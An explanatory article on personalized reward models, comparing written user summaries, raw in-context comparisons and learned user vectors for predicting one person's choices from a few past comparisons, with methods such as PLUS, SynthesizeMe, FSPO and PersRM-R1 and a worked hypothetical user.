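# Predicting one person's preferences: written summaries, raw examples or learned vectors

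## The task: predicting a person's next choice from a few earlier ones

A reward model is a program, usually a language model, that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers train it to give higher numbers to responses people prefer. They then use the numbers to train a chatbot toward high-scoring responses, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or to choose which of several candidate responses to show the user. A personalized reward model scores responses for one particular person, using information about that person as well as the text.

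The data are comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a record of which response the user chose. Comparisons are useful where nobody can write down the correct answer in advance. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) gives helpfulness and coherence as examples. A user's earlier comparisons make up the history. The task is to predict from this history which response the same user will choose in a new pair, called the target pair.

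### From choices to scores

Most reward models connect choices to scores through a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a person chooses A over B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference r(A) − r(B). Equal scores give a 50% chance of choosing A, a lead of 1 for A gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both leaves the prediction unchanged. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) points out that a comparison therefore carries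 no information about the scores' absolute level.

The formula works poorly when people disagree. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives a simple example in which one user prefers a formal response to a prompt and another prefers a casual response to the same prompt. Let p be the probability that a shared reward model gives to "formal over casual". The first user's choice then has probability p and the second user's has 1 − p. The training objective is to maximize the product p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2, where both responses have the same score. The best shared model therefore predicts each user's choice no better than chance. A larger network would not help, because it would receive the same input for both users, and their recorded choices contradict each other.

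Uneven splits are only a little better. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) imagine a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. Always giving the majority's answer fails the same 49% every time. Giving each answer in proportion to its popularity fails everyone about half the time.

The remedy is to put the user into the formula:

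P(A over B | z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A | z) − r(B | z))))

Here r(A | z) is the score of response A given z, and z represents whatever information the model has about the user. Two users with different z can now get opposite rankings of the same pair of responses. An account number could serve as z, but it would tell the model nothing about a person who was absent from the training data. This is one reason Nam, Wan and colleagues (2026) build z from past conversations in *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

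Personalization doesn't help where people agree. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, treat disagreement between users as a precondition for any gain. Barreto and colleagues similarly conclude from a theoretical analysis that if everyone had the same tastes, the best personalized model would be no more accurate than the best shared one, and it might need more training data to match it.

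### One user in three forms

A hypothetical user, Mara, has compared four pairs of responses. In each pair, one response was short and named a source, while the other was long and named none. She chose the short, sourced response in three of the four pairs.

| Prompt | Response Mara chose | Response Mara rejected |
|---|---|---|
| How much coffee a day is safe? | 50 words, cites a food-safety agency | 300 words, no source |
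| Does cold weather cause colds? | 40 words, cites a medical review | 250 words, no source |
| Why did the Roman Republic fall? | 80 words, cites a historian | 400 words, no source |
| How do I repot an orchid? | 350 words, no source | 60 words, cites a gardening society |

To make a written summary, a language model reads the four comparisons and describes Mara's preferences in plain language. It might write, "Prefers brief, factual answers that name a source. Accepts longer answers for practical instructions." These fourteen words replace about 1,500 words of responses in the reward model's input, alongside the new prompt and the response to be scored. Nam and colleagues, whose PLUS method trains the summarizing model, limit summaries to 50 or 100 words, depending on the dataset. Mara could read such a summary and correct it. But the reward model receives only what the summary includes,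 so if the summarizer had ignored the orchid comparison, the exception for practical instructions would be missing from its input.

With in-context examples, nobody summarizes anything. The comparisons go into the input as they are, and for Mara it would look roughly like this:

> These are examples of my past preferences. Comparison 1: the prompt was "How much coffee a day is safe?"; I chose [the 50-word answer in full]; I rejected [the 300-word answer in full]. Comparison 2: [continues in the same format through the orchid comparison]. With this in mind, here is a new prompt: [the new prompt and a response to it].

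This input can go to a reward model trained on such inputs, or to an LLM judge, which is a general language model prompted to pick the better response. Either model has to find the pattern itself each time it makes a prediction. The input keeps all the detail, including the orchid, but it grows with every comparison Mara adds.

A user vector turns the history into a list of numbers. In one version, which both Barreto and colleagues and Bose and colleagues use, training on many people's choices produces a set of features that the model can compute for any response, and the user's vector says how much each feature counts for that user. The score is the weighted sum:

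r(response | z) = w₁f₁(response) + w₂f₂(response) + …

Suppose there were only two features, brevity and sourcing, and the short, sourced response in each of Mara's pairs scored one unit higher on both. Mara's vector could then be (0.55, 0.55), which gives that response a lead of 1.1. The logistic function turns this lead into a probability of 75%, which matches her three choices out of four. Her different choice in the orchid pair only makes the weights somewhat lower, since two features cannot represent "except for practical instructions". Learned features have no names, and there are usually more than two. Another version, variational preference learning, uses a neural network to compute the vector from the history. Nam and colleagues ran it with 512 numbers per user, and Mara would learn little from reading them.

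### Few choices, and no reasons attached

The evidence for z is very limited, whatever form z takes. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) put the usual number at 5 to 15 comparisons per user. They built a benchmark from two collections of real people's choices. The median user supplied 7 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors judge two anonymous chatbots, and 22 in PRISM, a set of recorded conversations with people from 75 countries. Both figures are somewhat high, since Ryan and colleagues had already dropped everyone with fewer than five comparisons. They also made the PRISM comparisons by pairing all the responses to the same message, so the typical user's 22 pairs come from only about five conversations and are far from independent.

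Mara's four comparisons are weak evidence of what she prefers. Someone choosing by coin toss would pick the short, sourced response at least three times in four with a probability of 31%. We also can't tell whether her choice in the orchid comparison reflects a real exception for practical questions or a moment's inattention. And if she had chosen the short response all four times, larger weights would always fit her history better under the Bradley-Terry formula, so a method for user vectors has to constrain the weights to avoid unjustified confidence. Bose and colleagues require each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to 1.

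The other difficulty is that a choice comes without its reason. Ryan and colleagues call this preference attribution: a user may have picked a response for what it said or for how it said it, and the record is the same in both cases. In Mara's history brevity and sourcing always appeared together. Her choices therefore fix only the sum of the two weights, at about 1.1, and leave the split between them open. Consider a target pair in which the short response has no source and the long one does:

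| Mara's vector (brevity, sourcing) | Fit to her four choices | Predicted chance that she picks the short, unsourced response |
|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 0) | identical | 75% |
| (0.55, 0.55) | identical | 50% |
| (0, 1.1) | identical | 25% |

A written summary has the same problem, since "likes brief answers" and "wants sources" describe the history about equally well. Copying the comparisons into the prompt only postpones the choice between these two explanations. Ten more comparisons like the first three would make Mara's general leaning clearer but still wouldn't separate the explanations. A single comparison between a short, unsourced answer and a long, sourced one would be more useful.

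Wrong attributions do occur in practice. Nam and colleagues ran a test with simulated users who each followed a fixed rule, always preferring either statements about cats or statements about dogs. A summarizing model without special training described one of these users as someone who prefers short, factual information and tends to reject detailed anecdotes. That description may well have fit the few responses in the history, but it was unrelated to the user's rule and didn't help the reward model predict the user's choice in the next pair about cats and dogs.

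### Measuring success

The usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of target pairs on which the model gives the higher score to the response the user chose. Researchers keep the target pairs out of the history so that the model cannot look up the answer. Random guessing gives 50%. Pairwise accuracy does not depend on the size of the difference between the two scores, so a model that scores the chosen response 0.01 higher gets the same credit as one that scores it 3 higher.

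For real people, though, the room for improvement lies between an unpersonalized baseline and an uncertain ceiling set by their own consistency, rather than between 50% and 100%. The baseline is trained on everyone's comparisons with no information about the individual, and it can beat guessing on Mara's choices because people agree about many responses. The value of personalization is the accuracy it adds to that baseline. The ceiling exists because people do not always repeat their own choices. Dong and colleagues suggest that human consistency probably stays below 0.9, but this is a rough guess based on reliability standards for questionnaires, not a measurement on chatbot responses. Simulated users have no such ceiling because they follow their rule every time.

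An accuracy figure also depends heavily on what was new to the model at test time. Three conditions recur in the literature:

- **Known users, new prompts.** Some of Mara's comparisons were in the training data, and the target pairs are other comparisons of hers. A model can do well here by storing something about each person in the training set.
- **Held-out users.** Training included none of Mara's comparisons. The model receives her history for the first time at the test and has to infer her preferences from it. A service with new customers faces this situation every day.
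- **New topics.** The target pairs concern subjects that the history, or the training data as a whole, did not cover. If Mara's target pair consists of two wedding toasts, her taste for brevity may carry over, but a taste for citations hardly will.

A test can change both the people and the topic at once. Nam and colleagues trained models on users who liked cats or dogs and tested them on new users who liked birds or rabbits. If accuracy drops in such a test, we can't tell which change caused it.

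### Two data budgets

A claim that a method "needs only ten comparisons" nearly always refers to comparisons from the new user. It is easy to overlook that developers may have first trained the model on tens of thousands of comparisons from other people. In a test with simulated users, Bose and colleagues collected 45 comparisons from each of 1,000 training users, 45,000 in all, and then 9 from each new user. For summaries of Reddit posts judged by real annotators, they trained on 100 or 150 comparisons from each of 20 people and used 50 from each new person. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses the same per-person limits for the Reddit data. Barreto and colleagues trained on about 61,000 comparisons and adapted to a new simulated user with 10 or 30.

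Training on a large set of comparisons settles the features, so a new user's small set only has to determine a few weights. Training a separate reward model for each person removes the need for z, but each model then has to be learned entirely from that person's own choices.

The number of people the large budget covers also matters. Barreto and colleagues derived an upper bound on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error across the whole population. The bound shrinks toward zero as the number of people grows, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of that number, but with a fixed number of people it stays above zero however many comparisons each of them makes. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each one comes from a different person. That would be hard to follow literally for methods that learn to infer a user's preferences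 from a history, because they need several comparisons from the same person to train on. Poddar and colleagues list this need as the one extra requirement of their approach over ordinary RLHF. The bound is better read as a reason to recruit more people before asking the same ones for more choices.

Some methods try to reduce the large amount of preference data needed. *PerSPL* (2026) supplements a small number of comparisons per user with a shared pool of responses without user names or preference labels, and uses the reward model to predict the missing labels for each user. An LLM judge can work without any reward-model training. It needs Mara's history, as a summary or as raw comparisons, and otherwise relies on what the language model has already learned.

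## Written summaries of the user

A language model can easily describe Mara, but the description is hard to check because there is no correct summary to compare it with. Two methods, SynthesizeMe and PLUS, instead judge a summary by whether it helps a model predict choices the user really made. SynthesizeMe, by Ryan and colleagues, uses this test to select the material for the summary and leaves the language model unchanged. PLUS (Preference Learning Using Summarization), by Nam and colleagues, uses it to train the model that writes the summary.

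### SynthesizeMe: keeping the reasons that predict

SynthesizeMe needs some of the user's comparisons to build a summary and others to check it. Ryan and colleagues put each user's conversations in order of time and used the first half for building and the next fifth for checking. The last 30% supplied the target pairs. A frozen language model, meaning one whose weights stay fixed, then does all the work:

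1. The model reads one of the building comparisons without knowing which response the user chose. The prompt asks for one to three guesses about the user's tastes, adds that wrong guesses are fine, and then asks for a prediction. If the prediction is correct, the method keeps the comparison and the reasoning. Otherwise it discards both.
2. The method repeats this in ten trials on random subsets of the building comparisons. It puts the surviving reasoning from each trial into the prompt of an LLM judge, counts how many checking comparisons the judge gets right, and keeps the best trial.
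3. In a single call, the model reads the material from the best trial and writes a persona, usually a paragraph long.
4. The method runs ten more trials of guessing and checking, now with the persona in the prompt. The comparisons from the best trial become examples that accompany the persona.

The full output is therefore a summary plus examples, so a gain from the complete method may come from the examples. Ryan and colleagues suggest that the examples contain nuances of preference that are missing from the persona.

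Applied to Mara's history, the filter in step 1 removes some wrong guesses about her preferences, but not all. If the model guesses that a person asking about coffee wants a thorough explanation, it wrongly predicts the 300-word answer, so the filter discards that guess. But "she likes brief answers" and "she wants a source" both predict the 50-word answer, so the filter keeps both. With only two responses to choose from, even a guess that has nothing to do with Mara will pass about half the time.

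The checking comparisons should catch some of these accidents, but most users have very few of them. The median Chatbot Arena user has 7 comparisons, of which one or two are for checking. If ten trials guessed at random and independently, there would be a 94% chance that at least one got two checking comparisons right. The median PRISM user has about four, which lowers that chance to 48%, though those four probably come from a single conversation. These figures are only a guide, because real trials do better than random guessing and are not independent. Still, when a user has a short history, winning the selection is weak evidence that the reasoning is correct.

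Ryan and colleagues also optimized the instruction for writing personas. An automatic optimizer proposed 20 instructions and 20 sets of sample personas, tried 30 combinations of the two, and scored each by how much the resulting personas helped a judge predict other users' choices. The winning instructions are odd. In the one for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the model is a detective who needs a persona to solve a series of eerie events. The search only has to be run once, and an instruction optimized on PRISM also worked on Chatbot Arena.

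### PLUS: training the summarizer

PLUS uses two language models, a summarizer and a reward model. The summarizer reads two to four of the user's earlier comparisons and writes a short summary for the reward model. In the main experiments, the summarizer had 3 billion parameters and the reward model had between 0.5 and 3 billion.

Both models serve one objective, which is to make the loss L as small as possible:

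L(φ, θ) = −E[ log σ( r(A | z) − r(B | z) ) ], where the summarizer writes z from the history c

A is the response the user chose and B is the one the user rejected. φ and θ are the weights of the reward model and the summarizer, respectively, σ is the logistic function, and E is the average over the training comparisons and the summaries sampled from the summarizer. This is the personalized Bradley-Terry formula again, but z is now text. The loss is small when the summaries lead the reward model to give high probabilities to the users' choices.

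For a single summary, the expression after the E is the summarizer's reward: the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to the real choice. Suppose that Mara, in a new comparison, again chose a short answer with a source over a long one without. With invented scores, three possible summaries would earn the following:

| Summary | Score lead of the response Mara chose | Probability of her choice | Reward |
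|---|---|---|---|
| "Prefers brief answers that name a source" | 2 | 88% | −0.13 |
| "Is curious about health, history and plants" | 0 | 50% | −0.69 |
| "Likes long, thorough explanations" | −2 | 12% | −2.13 |

The summary of Mara's interests is accurate, but it gets no more reward than an empty summary would if the reward model had no other reason to favor either response. Accuracy increases the reward only when it helps the model predict her next choice.

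Training alternates between the summarizer and the reward model. In each round, the program draws a batch of histories, each with a comparison to predict, and the summarizer writes a summary of each history. The current reward model uses each summary to score the responses being compared, and these scores determine the summary's reward. The program then updates the summarizer to make summaries with high rewards more likely. Next, it holds the summarizer fixed and updates the reward model to predict the recorded choices better from the summaries. Over many rounds, the summarizer learns to include details that the reward model can use, and the reward model gets better at using them.

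Supervised learning works for the reward model because every comparison comes with the right answer, the user's choice. The summarizer has no such target, because the data contain Mara's choices but no example summary of her to imitate. Training also can't pass the reward model's error directly back into the summarizer's weights, as it does between the layers of a single network, because the summary consists of separate words. "Brief" can't be moved slightly towards "long" to measure whether the result improves. Nam and colleagues also stress that the usefulness of a summary is unknown until it is complete. For example, "Prefers brief" could be the start of a helpful sentence or a useless one.

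PLUS trains its summarizer with reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for the finished summary. Every word before the last gets a reward of zero, and an additional network estimates how much credit each word deserves. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), limits how much a single update can change the summarizer. A separate penalty discourages the summarizer from drifting far from the original language model.

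One could train the summarizer to copy summaries written by a stronger language model. That would solve the technical problem, but the summarizer would learn to include what the stronger model tends to mention, which may not help predict the user's preferences. Some evidence from a related task suggests that imitation can fall short even when correct answers exist. *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues* (2025) trained models to infer a user's preferences turn by turn from labeled conversations. Adding reinforcement learning improved the average alignment score by 22% over supervised training alone.

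This alternation can make the summarizer's training unstable, because the same summary can earn a different reward from one round to the next as the reward model changes. Nam and colleagues chose PPO partly because it had handled similar changes in systems where several agents learn at once. They warn that training may still be sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. As possible remedies, they suggest freezing the summarizer after one pass through the data or first training the reward model on summaries from an untrained summarizer.

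### Cats, dogs and the one fact that predicts

The test with simulated cat and dog lovers shows what this training changes. The summarizer sees three earlier choices, and a useful summary has to contain a single fact, the preferred animal. Besides the untrained summary about short facts and anecdotes, Nam and colleagues published these, abridged here:

| Summarizer | Content of the summary | Help with a new cat-or-dog pair |
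|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Likes affectionate and playful pets; focus on loyalty, playfulness and exploration | Little: the traits suit dogs somewhat better but fit both animals |
| Untrained | Likes pets that vary in behavior or communication, such as vocal range or hunting habits | Little: neither trait identifies the animal |
| Trained with PLUS | Wants information about cat behavior and properties, and nothing about dogs | Decisive |

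The untrained summaries may well fit the three choices behind them. The trained summarizer has an advantage because it has learned which difference between users to look for from nearly 2,000 comparisons by other people in which only the animal mattered. An instruction that named cats and dogs might have worked about as well here, but a developer can write one only if they already know what divides the users.

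The examples also make the untrained summarizer look worse than it was, because Nam and colleagues picked them from its mistakes. A reward model using its summaries still predicted 96.2% of the choices in this test. Training the summarizer made a much larger difference in their more complex simulated tests, where the relevant preference was harder to spot.

### RLPF and its fixed predictor

The idea of rewarding a summary for the predictions it supports came from work on recommendations. In *RLPF* (reinforcement learning from prediction feedback), Wu, Ning and colleagues (2025) trained a summarizer on lists of 50 films, books or places that a person had rated. A second language model, given only the summary, picked the person's next film, book or place from four options. The summarizer received a reward when the pick was correct, along with a smaller reward for keeping the summary short.

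RLPF keeps the predictor frozen while training the summarizer. This makes training simpler than in PLUS, because there is no reward model to train and the standard for a good summary stays fixed. But the summarizer has to adapt to a predictor that can't learn to use its summaries better. The frozen predictor was still good enough for predicting the next item. Trained summaries beat untrained ones by 13.4% on average, and they beat the full list of activities by 12.4% while making the input 74% shorter. These gains don't carry over directly to reward models, because choosing the next film is a different problem from choosing between two answers to the same question.

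*POPI* (2025) applies the same principle to the chatbot itself. Its summarizer writes several summaries for each user, and each summary's reward depends on how well it helps the chatbot's probabilities distinguish the response the user preferred from the one they rejected. The method trains both the chatbot and the summarizer on this objective, without a separate reward model.

### What text makes possible

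A written summary can go into the prompt of almost any language model, including one that a developer can reach only through a paid service, whereas a user vector works only with a model trained to interpret it. Summaries trained on one task can also help with others. Wu and colleagues found that their trained summaries gave better results than untrained ones in 16 of 19 tests on new tasks or datasets, such as predicting a person's favorite film genre. A language model that they trained directly to pick the next item reached 94% accuracy on that task but scored zero on the others.

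Users can also read their summaries. One PRISM participant rated factual accuracy at 100 out of 100 and personalization at 21. The participant's PLUS summary mentions detailed explanations, several credible sources, and a preference for facts over unsupported opinions. The participant could recognize this description or object to it. Nam and colleagues suggest showing people their summaries and letting them edit or delete parts. In Mara's case, a single correction ("I don't mind length, I want sources") would settle a question that her four comparisons leave open. The ability to correct a summary may be the strongest argument for using text, but none of these experiments measured whether users' corrections improve predictions.

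Written summaries can also be made without comparisons between responses. Most chatbot users see one response at a time and never choose between two. The version of variational preference learning that Nam and colleagues tested needs both a chosen and a rejected response for every item in the history, while a summarizer can use an ordinary conversation. When they removed the rejected responses and the preference labels from the histories in two simulated tests, the accuracy of PLUS changed by about one percentage point, down in one test and up in the other. However, the remaining responses were still the ones the users had chosen. A real transcript includes responses whether or not the user liked them, so it is probably less informative. Summaries have this advantage only over user vectors of this kind, since a developer can also put unlabelled conversations directly in a prompt.

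### Lost detail and fluent errors

How much a summary leaves out depends partly on its length. Wu and colleagues varied the target length of their film summaries and found that longer ones generally supported better predictions, although an automatic rater judged their quality lower. An accurate summary can also leave out important information. For *Wiki-Talkie* (2026), a benchmark of simulated participants in Wikipedia discussions, one author checked 50 generated profiles against the users' own pages and found that the pages supported the content of all 50. But the profiles varied considerably in what they emphasized, and the authors note that summarizing may lose the examples of a person's style that the raw history contains. For a person whose choices depend on tone, a few sentences in that tone may be more useful than a description such as "informal".

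Errors can be harder to notice than omissions because they are written as confidently as the rest of the summary. Wu and colleagues saw untrained summaries mention popular films, such as *The Godfather*, that were absent from the person's history. Training on prediction helped, though some invention remained. An automatic rater preferred the trained summaries for factual accuracy in 61% to 78% of pairings, depending on the dataset. *Learning Dynamic User Personas from Implicit Interaction Streams via Iterative Refinement* (2026) warns that a language model may read too much into noisy events, particularly early in a user's history, which is the stage most users in the preference data are at.

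A written summary of a user can depend heavily on which model writes it. In SynthesizeMe, Ryan and colleagues published ten personas of the same PRISM participant, each written by a different language model. The smallest Llama model wrote that the participant leans toward comprehensive discussions. A larger one described someone who puts practicality above elaborate or overly detailed responses, and the largest described someone who appreciates detailed information. Gemini 2.5 Flash described someone who dislikes verbose explanations. Depending on the summary, a reward model could get opposite advice about length, although all ten are based on the same person's choices.

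Some of a summary's content may not come from the user. The persona by Gemini 2.5 Pro mentions an appreciation for "contemporary approaches" and an interest in "creating positive change". The optimized instruction for the largest Llama model contains very similar phrases, so it describes the user's tastes before the summarizer has read any comparisons. It also calls for a persona that acknowledges the user's struggles with hopelessness. It is likely that the optimizer copied traits of a few training users into the instruction and that the model then included them in somebody else's persona. Two of the sample personas for the 8-billion-parameter model also include a made-up name and an approximate age for the user.

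Ryan and colleagues checked their personas against a sentence or two that each PRISM participant had written about what they wanted from a chatbot. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each persona was a strong match. With the largest Llama model, 56.1% of personas matched the right person's statement, while 46% to 47% matched a randomly chosen participant's. With the 8-billion-parameter model, 50.2% matched the right person's statement and the rate for random participants was again about 46% to 47%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Many people want clear, accurate and balanced answers, so a persona that fits a stranger can still be true of the user, but it gives a reward model little help in predicting how the user's preferences differ from other people's.

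## Raw comparisons placed in the prompt

In-context examples avoid a summarizer's omissions and inventions, because the model reads the user's comparisons themselves.

### The layout

Suppose Mara's target pair answers a question about reheating rice. One answer is short and names no source, and the other is long and names one. To score the short answer, a reward model would receive an input like this:

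> Earlier choices by this user:
>
> Prompt 1: How much coffee a day is safe? Chosen response: [the 50-word answer in full]. Rejected response: [the 300-word answer in full].
>
> Prompt 2: Does cold weather cause colds? Chosen response: [the 40-word answer in full]. Rejected response: [the 250-word answer in full].
>
> Prompt 3: Why did the Roman Republic fall? Chosen response: [the 80-word answer in full]. Rejected response: [the 400-word answer in full].
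>
> Prompt 4: How do I repot an orchid? Chosen response: [the 350-word answer in full]. Rejected response: [the 60-word answer in full].
>
> New prompt: Is it safe to reheat rice?
>
> Response to be scored: [the short answer in full]

The model returns one score for this input and another for the same input with the long answer at the end. It predicts that the person will prefer the answer with the higher score. An LLM judge usually receives both answers at once and picks the better one.

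Only the eight short labels in this long text record what Mara chose. A model that fails to connect them with the right responses can still use the questions Mara asks, but not her preferences between answers. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) suspect that this happens often, because most of their models' predictions stayed the same when the labels were swapped. When they added an instruction that explained the labels and told the model to rely on them, accuracy rose from 53.3% to 54.0% in one test with simulated users and fell from 60.5% to 58.8% in another.

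### Three models that can read the same prompt

The term "in-context learning" covers several methods that share little beyond placing raw comparisons in the prompt. Wang and colleagues, for example, use it for both their own trained reward model and the frozen LLM judge in SynthesizeMe.

A frozen LLM judge relies on language models' ability to continue a pattern from a few examples, in this case a person's taste. Ryan and colleagues tested this with a version of SynthesizeMe that leaves out the persona. The judge receives only selected comparisons, each with the reasoning that led the model to predict the user's choice correctly. A developer can replace the judge with a newer model because there are no trained weights to carry over.

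A reward model can also be trained with histories in its input. Developers show it many inputs like Mara's and adjust its weights until its scores agree with the recorded choices. The model may still not learn to infer preferences from a history. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, half the simulated users valued helpfulness and the other half honesty. Adding four comparisons to the input raised a small model's accuracy on its training data from 48% to 97%, but on new target pairs it reached only 53%. Wang and colleagues suggest that such models rely on shortcuts, such as which questions appear in the history. A particular set of four earlier questions could help a model recognize a training item and recall its answer, but this wouldn't help with a new item.

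The third version trains a model across many users so that it can adapt to a new user from a few examples. Its input may be identical to the second version's, and the boundary between the two is not sharp. The main difference is the training data, which must include enough users that inferring each one's preferences from their history works better than memorizing the users.

### How FSPO learns to adapt

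Few-shot preference optimization (FSPO) is the main example of this third version. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *FSPO*, treat each user as a separate small learning problem, an approach known as meta-learning. Training repeats five steps:

1. The program picks a training user.
2. It draws a few of the user's comparisons, four or eight in the main experiments, to serve as the history.
3. It draws another comparison by the same user as the target pair.
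4. The model receives the history and the target prompt, and the program measures how well the model's probabilities separate the chosen response from the rejected one.
5. The program adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

When the same user comes up again, the program draws a new history. The model therefore can't tie a user to one fixed set of examples. After training, the weights stay fixed, and a new person's comparisons simply go into the prompt. In symbols, training minimizes

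L(θ) = E over users [ E over that user's histories and target pairs [ ℓ(target pair | history) ] ]

where θ stands for the model's weights and ℓ is the error on one target pair.

FSPO has no separate reward model. The chatbot's own probabilities supply the score:

r(response | history) = β log( π(response | prompt, history) / π_ref(response | prompt, history) )

Here π is the model being trained, π_ref is a copy of it from before this stage, and β is a scaling constant. A response gets a positive score if training has made it more probable for a user with this history. The same model can therefore both score and generate responses.

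The preferred version of the error is ℓ = (h − 1/(2β))², where h is the log ratio for the chosen response minus the log ratio for the rejected one. With β = 0.1, one of the values Singh and colleagues tried, the error is smallest at h = 5, where the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one are e⁵, or about 148, times their starting value. The error rises again if the odds grow further, whereas the Bradley-Terry formula has no such stopping point.

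So few choices limit what any model can learn about a user. Singh and colleagues note that N choices between two responses can distinguish at most 2ᴺ users. If everyone judges the same pairs, that is 16 users for four comparisons and 256 for eight.

### Over a million synthetic preferences

Singh and colleagues found no public collection of real choices that was large and varied enough for this training, so they generated one with language models. It contains 1.378 million examples, about 994,000 for training and development and the rest for testing. Some simulated users differ in the film and book reviews they like, and others in how much education an explanation should assume. The largest group asks general questions, such as what to do at the weekend, and includes 1,500 personas built from combinations of age, gender and location.

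For the general questions, a language model first lists several viewpoints on a question and then writes a response from each, which makes the responses differ in ways that people could care about. Someone who wants to learn to cook might get one response that recommends online videos and another that recommends a class. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the average similarity between responses to the same question fell from 0.94 with ordinary random sampling to 0.71 with viewpoints and several models.

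The personas also need enough detail to settle the choices. A persona that doesn't mention food might prefer vegan cake in one comparison and a steakhouse in the next. When a persona leaves a choice open, GPT-4o picks a response at random and adds a sentence to the persona that justifies the pick. It then relabels all of the user's comparisons with the completed persona. Singh and colleagues found that this step reduced the entropy of the labels, a measure of how unpredictable they are, from 0.64 to 0.13 nats. That is roughly the difference between a 66–34 split and a 97–3 split when the same persona judges the same pair repeatedly. They also showed each pair in both orders and removed it if the label depended on the order.

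This consistency gives the model a clear pattern to learn, but it also makes the simulated users easier to predict than most real people. For example, someone who likes vegan cake may still choose the steakhouse for a birthday.

### Describing the user before answering

FSPO has an optional step that combines raw examples with a written summary. The model reads the history, writes a description of the user, and then answers the new prompt using both. Singh and colleagues call this user description rationalization, or RAT. An earlier version of the paper, *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025), calls it chain-of-thought.

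The model learns to write better descriptions from pairs of its own attempts, where the better attempt is the one closer in meaning to the persona that produced the choices. RAT therefore needs a correct description to compare with during training, which is available only for simulated users. PLUS doesn't need one, because it rewards a summary for the predictions it supports. Once trained, the RAT model can still describe a real person from their comparisons.

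Singh and colleagues measured the effect on the responses the model wrote. GPT-4o read the true persona and chose between a personalized response and one from the original model, which had no information about the user. These are the win rates with eight comparisons in the history:

| Simulated users | Examples only | Examples and description |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews, tastes covered in training | 80.4% | 92.3% |
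| Reviews, new combinations of tastes | 73.6% | 84.6% |
| General questions | 82.6% | 90.3% |

On the general questions, the original model reached 90.9% when given the true persona, so the description provided nearly all the benefit of knowing that persona. But a model trained on the same kind of data without any user information won 72.4% of the time. Much of FSPO's lead over the original model therefore comes from ordinary training, and personalization accounts for only part of its margin above 50%.

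The win rates may also be biased toward the description step, because training brings the description closer to the persona and the judge then grades the response against that same persona. Singh and colleagues did not report pairwise accuracy with and without the step, and their results with real participants don't separate the two versions either, so it is unclear how much the description would help a reward model predict a real person's choices.

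One published example shows how approximate a description can be. The true persona is a 53-year-old travel blogger who loves spontaneous adventures. The model described a thoughtful, nature-loving person who values human connection more than technology. Some of this fits her, but the description omits the blog and the adventures. It also says she suggested house swapping, although she had probably only picked a response that mentioned it.

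### PersRM-R1 and the user's own writing

A model can also read something the user wrote. *PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model that receives one text by a person, a new prompt and two candidate responses. The model writes an analysis of the person's style, including tone and phrasing, and then scores each response by how well it matches that style.

The training data came from news articles, emails and essays by 63 authors. For each prompt, the better response was either another text by the same author or a copy of one of that author's texts with up to six words replaced by synonyms. The worse response came from a different author or from a language model, which either wrote something loosely related or tried to imitate the author's style. A larger language model then compared the responses and explained its scores. Li and colleagues discarded explanations that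 favored the wrong response and trained PersRM-R1 to reproduce the rest.

The model was then trained with reinforcement learning. An analysis earned +1 if it gave the better response the higher score, 0 if it didn't, and −1 if the output had the wrong format. This stage let the model find criteria that were missing from the explanations it had copied. For example, one author built an essay on gender discrimination around his experience as a male secretary, and the model identified argument through personal narrative as the important feature. On news articles by authors it had not seen, the 7-billion-parameter version reached 93.8%, up from 77.6% before training. Copying explanations alone gave 86.1%, and reinforcement learning alone gave 83.7%. A Llama model ten times the size did about as well without this training, at 94.3%.

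These figures aren't comparable with accuracy on people's choices, because nobody in the data chose between two responses. The "preferred" response is the author's own, so the test measures whether the model can recognize a writing style. That is useful for drafting emails in someone's voice, but people don't always want to read the kind of writing they produce. Mara might write long, rambling emails and still prefer short answers from a chatbot.

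### Choosing examples from a long history

A user with hundreds of comparisons has too many for one prompt, so the developer needs a rule for choosing among them. Suppose only two of Mara's four comparisons fit, in the order she made them, and the new question is how to prune a rose bush:

| Rule | Comparisons in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Random | Any two, with a 50% chance of including the orchid |
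| Most recent | The Roman Republic and the orchid |
| Most similar to the new prompt | The orchid and one other |
| Most useful for earlier predictions | Probably two of the first three |

Random selection is simple and works well in training, where FSPO uses it to vary the histories. In tests with simulated users, Singh and colleagues averaged the results over several random histories per person so that they didn't depend on one lucky selection. But a prediction for a real user comes from one prompt, and it may depend on which examples that prompt includes.

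Choosing the most recent comparisons helps if the user's tastes change, but these may all come from a single conversation and repeat the same evidence.

To find similar comparisons, a program can turn each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then select the earlier prompts closest to the new one. *PrLM* (2025) uses BGE, a retriever of this kind, to build personalized inputs for generating text. Li and colleagues suggest retrieval as future work for PersRM-R1. Neither paper shows that similarity is the best rule for predicting choices. Similarity works for the rose bush because Mara's exception concerns practical instructions, but the program would find no similar comparisons for a wedding toast.

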